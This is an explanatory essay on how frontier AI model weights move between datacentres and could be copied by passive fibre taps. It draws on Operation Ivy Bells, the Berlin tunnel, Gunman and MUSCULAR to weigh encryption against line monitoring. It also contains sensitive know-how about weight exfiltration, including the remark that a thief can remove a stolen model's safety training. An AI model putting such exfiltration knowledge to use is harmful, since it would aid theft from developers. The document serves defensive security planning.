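# Passive tapping of links between datacentres and the theft of frontier model weights: what Operation Ivy Bells implies for encrypting and monitoring weight transfers

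## What are model weights, why do they travel between datacentres, and what is a passive tap?

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a full copy of them can run the model without its developer. Developers send weights between datacentres over optical fibre. States have copied traffic from communication cables for decades, often without the owners noticing. In Operation Ivy Bells, for example, the United States tapped a Soviet undersea cable during the Cold War. This history raises the question of whether companies that build frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, can rely on encrypting weight transfers or also need someone to monitor the line.

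### Model weights

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. They begin as random values, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the output is useful. In *Security*, a conference talk on protecting datacentres, Thiergart (2025) described weights as massive matrices, or tables of numbers. Developers keep them mostly in datacentres full of AI chips, though Thiergart said some copies were still on researchers' laptops.

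Most of what a developer spends on a model goes into producing this one file. RAND (2024), an American research organisation's report on protecting weights from theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To build an equivalent model, a rival needs chips, training data and know-how. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees have to know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

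A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. It can close a customer's account or withdraw a model from sale, but a stolen copy runs on someone else's machines without any contact with the developer, and the thief can copy it again and pass it on. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

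The thief can change the model as well as run it. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and Thiergart pointed out that whoever steals the weights can remove that safety training. Further training can change a model substantially. In one legitimate case, the software company Cursor took Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters whose Chinese developer had published the weights, and trained it further for programming. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the retrained model a score of 61.3 on Cursor's own programming benchmark, up from 36.0 for the original. This took considerable computing power and skill, and removing refusals is a different task, but the original developer had no technical means of preventing either kind of retraining.

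### The lines between datacentres

An inter-datacentre link is an optical fibre connection over which two datacentres exchange data. A laser at one end turns bits into light, and a receiver at the other turns the light back into bits. The datacentres may be on the same campus or on opposite sides of a continent.

Companies get such links in several ways. A company may own the cable, or some of the glass strands in it, along with the equipment at both ends. It may lease from a carrier, either by renting unlit strands and attaching its own equipment, or by renting a fixed amount of capacity and leaving the equipment to the carrier. Or it may send its data over a line shared with many other customers, as on the ordinary internet. Private fibre means fibre or capacity reserved for one company, whether owned or leased. Other people may still be able to reach the cable, because most of it usually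 runs outside the company's fences.

According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre to connect its AI datacentres, which lengthened its total fibre network by more than a quarter in one year. It laid some of the cables for this purpose and converted others that it had acquired years before, so even a line that one company controls today may have been built or owned by others.

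Encryption in transit scrambles data before it enters a line, so that only the holder of the key at the far end can read it. Anyone who copies the signal along the way gets the scrambled data, called ciphertext. RAND treats encryption in transit as a fairly basic precaution. At the second of its five security levels, it tells developers not to move weights over public or unencrypted channels.

### When weights cross a link

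The most obvious reason to move weights is to release a model. A developer that sells access to a model runs it in many datacentres at once, to have enough chips and to be near its customers, and each datacentre needs the whole set of weights. Some of these datacentres belong to other companies. Amazon and Google, for instance, both offer Anthropic's Claude models from their own clouds. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and installation at a separate organisation that runs the model itself. If these are not all in one building, the weights have to travel, and they go by fibre unless somebody carries them on disks.

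Weights also travel for backup. During training, developers regularly save the state of the model in files called checkpoints, so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. A checkpoint for resuming training is larger than the weights alone, because it also holds the running figures that the training procedure needs. If the developer wants the backup to survive a fire or a flood, it has to keep a copy at another site. Testing can also move weights between sites. Cursor evaluated its model during training by copying checkpoints from the cluster that stored them to a serving cluster in another region.

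Training itself now extends over several sites. *Gemini* (2023) describes how Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own chips in multiple datacentres, joined by the company's network. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same arrangement for the next generations of chip and model, with groups of 8,960 chips in different datacentres working in step, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) restates it. Microsoft followed with two sites it calls Fairwater, in Wisconsin and Atlanta. It says it built them so far apart because of the availability of land and power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that large training jobs, now in the trillions of parameters, are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility.

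Most of the traffic in multi-site training consists of adjustments to the weights rather than the weights themselves. In the usual scheme, called data parallelism, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. The sites then exchange the adjustments they have calculated, average them, and apply the same change to every copy. The exchange involves about as many numbers as the model has weights, but the adjustments can't be used to reconstruct the model without a copy of the weights they apply to. The full weights cross the link when a new site joins or when a site has to replace a lost copy. *Gemini* mentions that, after a hardware failure, Google restored the lost state directly from an intact copy elsewhere in the system. If the nearest intact copy is in another building, this kind of recovery sends the model over the link. At the scale of Gemini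 2.5, hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour, though most such repairs would presumably stay inside one site.

Newer methods exchange far less data because each region works on its own for longer and shares results less often. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google used such a method to train a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight datacentres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, where conventional training needed 198. A 12-billion-parameter model is small by the standards of 2026, so this does not prove that frontier training will go the same way. Douillard notes that existing internet connections between datacentres can roughly supply such speeds without new custom-built networks, so if frontier training does adopt these methods,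 its traffic might move from private fibre to lines that many parties share.

The most frequent transfers come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. One group of machines runs copies of the model to produce attempts, which a scoring program or a human judge rates. A second group uses the ratings to update the weights, then sends the new weights to the first group, which starts on the next batch of attempts. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ByteDance and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, explains why the two groups are sometimes in different datacentres. Producing the attempts can take more than 90 per cent of the training time, so developers use extra chips wherever they are available, and the most suitable chips may be in another building because the company bought them in a separate purchase.

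Ye and colleagues write that in such a set-up, the updated weights go out every few minutes to every few tens of minutes, and each update for a large model runs to terabytes (trillions of bytes). An update every ten minutes comes to 144 a day. ByteDance uses the TensorHub system in production, but the paper's cross-datacentre figures come from tests. In those tests, the system cut the time that remote chips spent idle by a factor of up to 19, by not sending the same data over the long line more than necessary. A complete copy of each new version still has to cross that line at least once.

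Engineers have since found that most of what they were sending had not changed. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA and Aalto University, reports that one step of reinforcement learning altered only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of the weights in six openly available models. The models store each weight in 16 bits, and most adjustments are so small that rounding erases them. A sender can therefore transmit only the differences. Cursor did this for Composer 2. At every training step it uploaded the differences, a few gigabytes for a model of a trillion parameters, to Amazon's cloud storage, and clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them and rebuilt the weights. An outside company, Fireworks AI, provided the machines that ran the copies, and the clusters did not need a direct connection to Cursor's training site. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a similar design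 in which one training cluster serves machines at several cloud providers or in several regions.

A recording of differences alone is of little use to an eavesdropper, because each set of differences fits only the version from which the sender computed it. But every remote site has to receive a full copy once before it can use the differences, and an eavesdropper who had that copy in readable form could use the later differences to keep it current.

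### How large a transfer is and how long it takes

The size of the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one occupies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has two trillion parameters and that its developer stores each in one byte. The weights then come to 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. On a line that carries 800 gigabits, or 800 billion bits, per second, the transfer takes

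16,000 gigabits ÷ 800 gigabits per second = 20 seconds.

At two bytes per parameter, the precision in Jiang and colleagues' measurements, the transfer takes 40 seconds. The line speed in this example is an assumption. Microsoft quotes 800 gigabits per second for the connections between chips inside a Fairwater site, but its two announcements give no speed for the fibre between sites.

Publicly reported speeds for real transfers between distant sites are much lower. Jiang and colleagues sent a 247.2-gigabyte checkpoint between two Amazon regions through cloud storage in 750 seconds, or about 2.6 gigabits per second. They give a time of 87.5 minutes for a trillion-parameter model. The table shows how long the same illustrative 2 terabytes would take to transfer at several published speeds.

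| Speed | Origin of the figure | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 800 Gbit/s | Assumed for the example | 20 seconds |
| 10 Gbit/s | Fastest links between clouds in *AuroraRL* | 27 minutes |
| 5 Gbit/s | Upper speed in Douillard's four-region training run | 53 minutes |
| 2.6 Gbit/s | Transfer between Amazon regions by Jiang and colleagues | 1 hour 41 minutes |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 300. Which row is closer for a given developer depends on whether it has its own fibre and how much of it the transfer may use. The difference matters fairly little for security, because even two hours is a short time for a listener who can leave a device in place for months.

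A tap on a telephone cable yields useful information slowly, over many conversations, most of them dull. By contrast, an eavesdropper who records one complete weight transfer in readable form has the model and doesn't need to come back. A developer may split the transfer over several lines, so that a tap on one of them captures only part of the weights. If the developer has also encrypted the data, the recording is ciphertext, which is useless until somebody obtains the key or breaks the cipher.

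The size of the weights also helps defenders. RAND assumes that frontier models are large enough to make unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent, since an intruder has to get terabytes out of the datacentre and monitoring can catch a sudden outflow of that size. RAND's fourth level adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. These measures do nothing against a tap on the link, because the developer itself is sending the weights in an authorised transfer and the eavesdropper only has to copy them as they pass.

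### Passive taps

A passive tap is a device that copies the signal on a line without changing or interrupting the data. Security engineers distinguish this kind of passive attack from an active one. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definitions, as cited by the security firm Encryption Consulting (2021), a passive attack "does not alter systems or data", while an active attacker transmits data to affect a system. An active attacker on a line might change part of a message, insert a false one, replay an old one or block all traffic.

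Tampering and copying call for different defences. If somebody alters a few thousand weights on their way between two datacentres, the receiving computer can detect the change with a message authentication code, a short value that sender and receiver each compute from the data and a secret key. If the data has changed, the two values disagree. If somebody instead copies the transfer with a passive tap, the data arrives unaltered and the values agree, so the check does not reveal the copying. Encryption protects against copying because the eavesdropper cannot read the recording.

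A passive tap also leaves none of the traces that investigators look for after a computer break-in. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, notes that a skilled intruder can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never learn of the theft. But that intruder has still used a password or exploited a flaw to get into the owner's systems, and may have left a log entry. A passive tap on the fibre involves no login, opens no files, and doesn't alter logs or data in transit, so there is nothing for the computers at either end to detect. It may leave a physical trace in the fibre, but finding it requires monitoring the light in the line rather than the data.

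Network engineers use passive optical taps every day to monitor their own systems. Profitap's *Introduction to TAPs*, a manufacturer's guide, describes its fibre taps as fully passive and unpowered, and presents this as a safety feature because a device that needs no electricity cannot bring down the link when the power fails. In commercial use, "TAP" is short for test access point. Rapid7's *Network Requirements for Network Sensor Deployment*, a security product's documentation, says that customers can install a tap between their firewall and their network switch, where it copies the traffic to a monitoring tool that looks for intruders. A tap is hostile when the copy goes to someone the owner of the line has not authorised.

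### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection a link needs depends on who might want the data it carries. RAND sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 can probably stop attackers of the matching category, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most OC5 operations. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reprints these definitions and applies them to trade secrets other than weights.

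| Level | Attacker that the level should stop | Rough upper limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities (OC2) | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
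| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She stressed that the companies do not publish this information, and her estimate is now a year and a half old. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and eavesdropping and wiretaps together make up one of them. RAND's definitions suggest that the attackers to consider for a long-distance line are those at OC4 and above, who can draw on a state's resources, which RAND says include the interception of communication infrastructure.

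## What happened in Operation Ivy Bells, and how was it exposed?

In Operation Ivy Bells, the US Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA) tapped a Soviet military cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk, between the Kamchatka Peninsula and the Siberian mainland. The tap was in use from the early 1970s until about 1981. According to the public record, the Soviet Union did not notice the tap for most of that time and found it only after a former NSA employee sold the secret.

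Much of the operation is still classified. The main official source is a volume of NSA's internal history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*. NSA released a censored copy in 2011, and a government appeals panel released another in September 2024. According to a note in the volume, its conclusions are the author's and not necessarily NSA's. The volume follows the hunt for the spy almost day by day, but its account of the case does not include the tap's starting date, the names of the submarines or the date the device was lost. The public depends on journalists for those details, above all Sherry Sontag and Christopher Drew, who published *Blind Man's Bluff* in 1998. Many later retellings rely on that book, so their agreement is little evidence that the details are correct.

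### The cable and the tap

Sontag and Drew recount the operation in SPYSCAPE's podcast *Operation Ivy Bells*. The idea came from Captain James Bradley, the Navy's head of undersea intelligence, who guessed in 1970 that a cable must connect the submarine base on Kamchatka with the mainland. In October 1971 the Navy sent out Halibut, an old missile submarine converted for work on the seabed. The crew found the cable with the help of a sign on the shore that prohibited anchoring. Divers then attached a recorder to the outside of the cable, where it picked up the signals by induction without cutting the line.

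The first recorder ran for a matter of hours. Halibut left again in August 1972 with a much larger one. *On Operation Ivy Bells* (Milan, 2015) quotes *Blind Man's Bluff*, which describes the new device as nearly 20 feet long, about six tons in weight and able to record dozens of lines for months at a time.

The recorder could not transmit its recordings, so a submarine had to return for the tapes. Halibut did this first, and other submarines, including Seawolf and Parche, later took over. Blitz (2017), in *How Secret Underwater Wiretapping Helped End the Cold War*, says the visits took place a couple of times a year, while in the passage that Milan quotes, Halibut planted the device one year and retrieved it the next. Some popular accounts describe monthly visits, which is implausible for one submarine because Halibut needed a month just to get there. The conversations were therefore weeks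 or months old by the time NSA's linguists heard them. They were still valuable. According to the podcast, they included admirals' reports on missile tests, complaints about missing spare parts, and clues to where Soviet submarines would hide in a nuclear war.

The accounts differ on smaller points. According to the podcast, the cable lay under 300 feet of water, while Blitz gives the depth as 400 feet. The podcast also has high-level conversations on the first tapes. Blitz, who also interviewed the naval writer W. Craig Reed, reports that the first recordings were a jumble of overlapping voices and that technicians needed more attempts to separate them.

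Each visit could have exposed the operation, because a storm might force the submarine to the surface, where a Soviet ship could see it. In 1972 a storm snapped Halibut's anchor lines while divers were outside, and the submarine drifted towards the surface in daylight until the captain flooded it to drop it back onto the seabed. Another storm, which the podcast dates to 1980, drove Seawolf into the sand and onto the cable.

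### What the Soviets relied on instead of encryption

The tapes were so useful because Soviet officers spoke on much of the cable without encryption, as Bradley had expected. According to Blitz, Soviet cryptographers had a notorious backlog, and officers needed to talk quickly with the navy's most important base. Bradley reasoned that an unencrypted telephone line would suit them if it lay where no enemy could reach it.

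The Soviet Union had some grounds for thinking that the cable was safe from tapping. The cable was deep and close to the Soviet shore, and the Soviets had closed the Sea of Okhotsk to foreign vessels and put sound detectors in the water to catch intruders. Sontag told Blitz that the Soviets did not try to hide their cables, because it did not occur to them that anyone could send divers to walk on the bottom at that depth. They aimed their monitoring at ships approaching the area, and none of these accounts mentions any instrument that checked the cable itself.

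This explanation of what the Soviets were thinking is a reconstruction that comes from American officers and journalists, not from Soviet records. Part of it is Bradley's guess from before the first mission. The lack of encryption is better established, since American crews and linguists listened to the calls.

The Soviets also had a public warning in May 1975, nearly five years before the betrayal. Seymour Hersh's New York Times article *Submarines of U.S. Stage Spy Missions Inside Soviet Waters* quoted a source who said that American submarines could plug into Soviet communication cables on the ocean floor. Hersh's sources all agreed that Moscow knew about the wider submarine programme, called Holystone, though perhaps not where the boats were at any given time. The Washington Post had described submarine eavesdropping in 1974, according to its later article *Earlier Spy Reports Went Unprosecuted*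 (1986).

White House memos from the week after Hersh's article survive in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Intelligence* file. The Navy wanted to continue planning for the operation unless the Soviets reacted. The next submarine was not due in the operating area until 7 July, which left several weeks to see how they responded. The Navy also opposed an FBI investigation into the leak, arguing that publicity might provoke the Soviets. The memos refer to Holystone as a whole, and censors have removed some passages, so they do not prove that officials were discussing this particular cable.

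The tap continued to produce recordings for years after the 1974 article. Soviet officials may have dismissed the article's claim, or searched and found nothing. Pentagon officials told reporters that the article had led the Soviets to tighten security offshore. If so, the Soviets responded to a warning about eavesdropping by strengthening the guard around their waters, which had already failed to prevent the tap.

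### How Ronald Pelton sold the secret

Ronald Pelton was a Russian-language intercept operator in the US Air Force, then spent about fifteen years at NSA, where he worked on some of its most sensitive collection projects. He filed for bankruptcy in April 1979 and resigned that July. On 14 January 1980 he telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to discuss something interesting. The FBI recorded the call, but he did not give his name. He arrived the next day, hours before the agreed time, and agents photographed only his back.

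Inside the embassy, according to NSA, Pelton showed an internal NSA document to Vitaly Yurchenko, a colonel in the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, and then described the tap on the cable from Kamchatka to the Vladivostok area. Pelton left with $500 and instructions for the next contact. KGB officers later questioned him in Vienna, for some 44 hours in 1980 and again in 1983. He had asked for $400,000 but received $35,000 over five years.

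In 1981 American satellites showed Soviet ships over the site, including a salvage vessel. The Navy sent Parche to fetch the recorder, but the divers could not find it. The Soviets had already lifted it off the seabed. Sontag says in the podcast that one of the parts inside carried the words "Property of the United States". The date is less certain than most retellings suggest. SPYSCAPE places the sighting shortly before Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, and Blitz says the operation ended abruptly after Pelton's visit to the embassy in 1980.

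The Navy at first blamed Seawolf, whose fall onto the cable could have caused interference and brought out a repair ship. But Richard Haver, a naval intelligence official, worked out that the Soviet ship that found the tap had set out before Seawolf's accident, so something else must have prompted the voyage. The ship had come from a base in the Baltic, round South America. In a report of 30 January 1982, Haver argued that there were two leaks, one affecting operations in the Atlantic and one in the Pacific, but his superiors ignored it. The two leaks were Pelton and the Walker spy ring, which sold Navy cipher keys.

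Nobody identified Pelton until Yurchenko defected to the United States in the summer of 1985. Yurchenko remembered a former NSA employee but not his name. Only a few people at the agency had supposedly known about Ivy Bells, yet the investigators' first list of suspects had 954 names. They cut it to twelve and began playing the recorded phone calls to former supervisors. The fourth person who listened thought the voice was Pelton's.

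The case still almost collapsed. Yurchenko, the FBI's only witness, went back to the Soviet Union on 4 November, and the FBI had no evidence of recent contact between Pelton and the Soviets. On 24 November two agents invited Pelton to a hotel in Annapolis and played him the recording. He talked, apparently because he thought they wanted him as a double agent, and that evening he marked the position of the tap on a map.

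NSA adds that the mark was "off by a considerable distance". Pelton may have remembered the place better in 1980, or the KGB may have had help from another source. But the Soviets may not have needed a precise position. They knew where their own cable ran and could search along it, though they had no reason to do so until they learned that somebody had tapped it.

### The trial and what it left out

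Pelton's trial began in May 1986. To show the jury that he had done serious harm, the prosecution had to reveal at least one valuable secret. NSA chose Ivy Bells, presumably because the Soviets already had the recorder. The agency was determined to protect everything else, especially its work on Soviet ciphers, which Pelton had also described to the KGB. An FBI agent testified about what Pelton had admitted. *Agent details Pelton's sale of spy secrets* (Gertz, 1986) reported that the court knew the tap only as "Project A". Jurors saw the map Pelton had marked, but prosecutors kept it from the public, according to *Spy Chiefs Describe Danger in Reporting Secrets Obtained by Soviets*, a news report on the trial.

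The jury convicted Pelton on four of six counts. NSA's historian says he was sentenced to three consecutive life terms plus ten years, but other accounts say the terms were concurrent. Pelton left custody in November 2015.

The government tried to keep the press from publishing the same material. Benjamin Bradlee, editor of the Washington Post, argued in December 1985 that publication could do no harm, since Pelton had already told the Soviets about the tap. General William Odom, the director of NSA, replied that the Soviets did not know many aspects of the operation. After months of argument and a telephone call from President Reagan to the publisher, the Post ran the story. *Eavesdropping System Betrayed* (Woodward and Tyler, 1986) reported that the Soviets had obtained the device, but the Post left out its description of the technology, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Washington Post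 Spy Story Altered After Reagan Call*.

Censors have also cut several passages of the NSA history, mostly those on what Pelton told his questioners in Vienna and how much damage it did. He had given away much more than the cable tap. Ivy Bells is so well known partly because, of the operations he betrayed, it was the one the government was prepared to discuss in court.

### The Berlin tunnel

An earlier tap ended in a similar way. In the mid-1950s the CIA and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service dug a tunnel about 450 metres long from the American sector of Berlin into the Soviet sector, where they tapped underground cables that the Soviet military used. They recorded calls and telegraph traffic from May 1955 until April 1956.

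The KGB knew about the tunnel before digging began, because George Blake, a British intelligence officer secretly working for the Soviets, had passed on the plan early in 1954. The KGB let the project go ahead because a sudden change in the use of the cables would have pointed to a traitor among the few people who knew about the tunnel. Historians generally regard the recorded traffic as genuine, which means the KGB let Soviet army conversations leak for eleven months to protect Blake.

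When the Soviets finally decided to end the tap, they made its discovery look accidental. Heavy rain had damaged the cables that April, and a repair crew dug down and found the tap. The CIA studied the circumstances and concluded that the discovery was bad luck. It learned otherwise in 1961, when information from a Polish defector led to Blake's arrest.

### Do people expose taps more often than instruments do?

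In both cases a person revealed the tap, and the evidence for this is good. Pelton and Blake both confessed. In Pelton's case, Yurchenko also remembered the meeting, and the Soviet ship was at sea before the accident that might otherwise have explained its voyage. In 2013, documents leaked by an NSA contractor also exposed MUSCULAR, a more recent tap on links between technology companies' datacentres.

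The Berlin tunnel and Ivy Bells are little evidence of how often an owner who inspects a line would find a tap, because detection instruments were hardly tested in either case. The KGB knew about the tunnel before there was anything to detect, and the Soviets seem to have had no equipment monitoring the cable in the Sea of Okhotsk. Ivy Bells does show that an owner who does not inspect a line can miss a tap on it for years.

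The sample is also biased, because the public hears only about exposed operations, and some kinds of exposure are more public than others. A spy may end up in court, and a defector may write a book. An owner who finds a tap by inspection has good reasons to say nothing, such as feeding the eavesdropper false information, studying the device or avoiding embarrassment. Suppose owners discover twenty taps, ten through informants and ten through inspection. If eight of the informant cases become public but only one of the inspection cases does, informants will appear to account for eight in nine discoveries, when their true share is half.

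Some technical discoveries are on record, and the NSA history describes one, Gunman, at length. In January 1983 technicians from another country, whose name is redacted, were working on teleprinters in their Moscow embassy when they noticed electrical components with four wires instead of two. The machines contained Soviet bugs. After the technicians told NSA, the agency removed eleven tons of equipment from the American embassy in Moscow under the pretext of a safety inspection. About 25 technicians searched it around the clock and found nothing for two months. Then one of them X-rayed an electric typewriter, which NSA had treated as a low priority, and saw a device in a metal bar under the keyboard. The agency eventually found sixteen such typewriters, with batteries dated 1976 and 1979.

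The Gunman search began when somebody looked closely at a machine, not with a tip from a spy or defector, and it ended with an X-ray. Hundreds of kilometres of cable can't be X-rayed the way a typewriter can. But in both Gunman and Ivy Bells, evidence was there to find, and the owner needed a specific warning before it searched in earnest. In 1978, NSA staff had found an unexplained antenna in an embassy chimney, tuned to the same frequencies as the typewriter bugs, but did not understand its purpose.

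In a case closer to a line tap, Time magazine reported that NSA officials at a site near Washington discovered in early 1981 that someone had got into a supposedly secure cable and taken a large amount of classified information. They suspected an Eastern bloc spy agency. Time described this as one of a series of coups by both sides that had never been made public. If the officials found the intrusion by technical means, it fits the secrecy argument, because the victims kept their discovery quiet.

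Some discoveries do become public, though, as Gunman did in 1985, about a year after the X-ray. If owners had found many cable taps by inspection during the Cold War, more of those cases would probably have leaked or been declassified by now. The record supports the view that people have exposed some important taps, but we can't tell from it what share people exposed and what share instruments did, and the causes it lists are open to doubt. Without Yurchenko's defection, histories might still say that Seawolf's accident exposed Ivy Bells, just as the CIA believed for five years that a Soviet repair crew had found the Berlin tunnel by luck.

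Exposure by an informant also tends to come late, which is a problem for a company that sends model weights over a fibre. The Soviets got their warning after more than eight years of recordings. They could still protect later conversations, but a developer whose weights were copied in the first month would gain very little from finding out in the ninth year. The developer also can't influence whether someone working for the eavesdropper reveals the tap.

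A betrayal may not reveal every tap. The United States had a second one on a cable in the Barents Sea, north of European Russia, and Pelton had not been cleared to know about it. Parche returned to the Arctic to collect tapes in 1986, about five years after the Soviets had taken the Okhotsk recorder and could examine it.

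## Has private fibre between a company's own datacentres been tapped?

Private fibre between a company's own datacentres has been tapped at least once. In a programme called MUSCULAR, the NSA and its British counterpart, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), copied traffic that Google and Yahoo were sending between their own datacentres. Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani revealed the programme in the Washington Post on 30 October 2013, using interviews with officials and documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

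### What the leaked documents contain

The Tico Times' reprint of the article, *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say*, quotes a top-secret report of 9 January 2013, according to which the NSA's collectors had sent 181,280,466 new records to the agency's headquarters in the previous 30 days, or about six million a day. The records included metadata, such as who had emailed whom and when, as well as text, audio and video. MUSCULAR was far from the largest programme of its kind. A related one, INCENSER, collected more than 14 billion records in the same period, according to another leaked document.

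The 181 million records are what the agencies sent on after filtering, so they must have copied much more. GCHQ put the entire flow into a buffer, which held three to five days of traffic before new data replaced the old. NSA's software then unpacked the special formats that Google and Yahoo used inside their networks, and filters picked out what the agency wanted. NSA could give the British operators up to 100,000 search terms for the filtering. The reporters noted that even this many terms could not easily account for millions of records a day.

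The published reports give little detail about where and how the links were tapped. The Post referred only to "undisclosed interception points". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers*, the agencies got in through a cable or switch that relayed the traffic through an unnamed telecommunications provider. It is also unclear whether every tapped line was private. The two companies had bought or leased thousands of miles of fibre for their exclusive use, but the Monitor notes that they also sent data over shared lines. However, Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, spoke of interception from "our private fiber networks".

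James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, said the Post had misstated facts and drawn wrong inferences. On 4 November the Post replied with more documents, which The Verge summarised in *New evidence surfaces that NSA and GHCQ tapped into Google and Yahoo* (2013). The NSA held data in formats that existed only inside the two companies' networks. The material included the protocol that Google's servers used to communicate with one another, data from Google's login system, and a Yahoo format called NArchive.

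This is strong evidence that the agencies were reading internal traffic, because they could not have found these formats on the public internet. It does not show how they copied the traffic, and the Post's reporters wrote that they knew only that the interception happened on British territory. Mike Hearn, a security engineer at Google, provided some indirect confirmation, since he evidently recognised the traffic as Google's. Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA* quotes him announcing that the traffic in the slides was "now all encrypted", which he said had ruined the agencies' work on understanding it.

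### Why the traffic was readable

Google had encrypted the connection between Gmail and its users by default since 2010. A front-end server at the edge of Google's network removed that encryption so that Google's other machines could store, search and copy messages. When Google copied messages to another datacentre, it largely sent them unencrypted. An NSA slide included a sketch of the point where the public internet met Google's network, with a note that encryption was "added and removed here!"

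A great deal of private data crossed these links, often without any action by the user. *Declaration of Ashkan Soltani* (2018), an expert statement for people suing the NSA, describes how Google's database Spanner splits data into segments called shards and moves them between datacentres to balance the load and keep data available if a site fails. One shard could hold a complete email or chat, and an eavesdropper who collected several could piece together messages split across them. Providers might copy even unsent drafts. Yahoo sometimes sent entire email archives, with years of messages and attachments, between sites.

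Both companies guarded their datacentres closely. Google had round-the-clock guards, heat-sensitive cameras and biometric checks on anyone who entered. The companies relied on exclusive use of the lines between datacentres to keep them secure, much as the Soviet navy had relied on the Sea of Okhotsk to protect its cable. Insiders told the Post that the companies had reason to think their internal networks were safe from spying.

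Another leaked slide gives a rough idea of how much encryption matters to a large collection programme. *Security at the Mercy of Advertising* (Soltani, 2014) gives the figures as 444,743 addresses collected from Yahoo, 105,068 from Hotmail and 33,697 from Gmail. Soltani linked Yahoo's high figure to its failure to encrypt webmail by default. The comparison is loose, because the slide came from a different NSA operation and the three services had different numbers of users.

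### How the agencies and companies responded

On the day the story appeared, General Keith Alexander, the director of NSA, said at a conference in Washington, "Not to my knowledge, that's never happened," according to Channel 4 News. But he went on to talk about servers, which NSA could reach only through a court order, and the Monitor noted that he did not directly address interception in transit. In a written statement, NSA denied that it used a presidential order on foreign intelligence to get around surveillance law and that it collected vast quantities of Americans' data this way. Techdirt's *NSA Issues Non-Denial Denial Of Infiltrating Google & Yahoo's Networks* (2013) complained that the agency was denying claims nobody had quite made.

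Yahoo's reply also addressed its datacentres rather than the lines between them. A spokeswoman said the company had strict controls to protect them and had not given any government agency access. That could be true even if somebody else was copying the traffic outside. Google first said it was troubled by the allegations and not aware of the activity. DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013) quotes a stronger statement from Drummond, who said the company was outraged. He added that it had long worried about this kind of snooping and so had been extending encryption, "especially the links in the slide".

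The NSA could already get much of the same data legally. Under a programme called PRISM, it could compel American companies to hand over data that matched court-approved search terms, and the companies whose links it tapped were already complying. Tapping the links abroad gave it more freedom, because the surveillance court had no jurisdiction there and the agency could presume that anyone using a foreign link was a foreigner.

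### Which companies were already encrypting their links

In 2012, about a year before MUSCULAR became public, Google approved a project to encrypt the traffic between its datacentres, although it had not found a tap. It sped the work up in June 2013, after the first reports about PRISM. Company officials described the project to the Post that September, in an article reprinted as HeraldNet's *Google tries to thwart Internet spying*. Google had already begun developing ALTS, its system for encrypting traffic between its own machines, in 2007, according to its *Application Layer Transport Security*.

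Google had not finished encrypting the traffic between its datacentres when the story broke. Hearn's announcement about the traffic in the slides came in early November. In March 2014, Google announced in *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability* that it now encrypted every Gmail message moving between its datacentres, which it said had been a top priority since the previous summer's revelations.

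Yahoo had announced no such plan by 30 October, and declined to tell reporters whether it would encrypt email inside its network. On 18 November it promised to encrypt all information moving between its datacentres by the end of March 2014, as reported in The Next Web's *Yahoo follows Google in protecting user data* (2013). Alex Stamos, its new head of information security, said the traffic was fully encrypted as of 31 March, nineteen weeks after the promise. SecurityWeek's *Yahoo Says Now Encrypting Traffic Between Datacenters, More Encryption Coming* reported his statement that week. The short interval suggests that Yahoo had lacked a reason to encrypt the traffic rather than the technology to do it.

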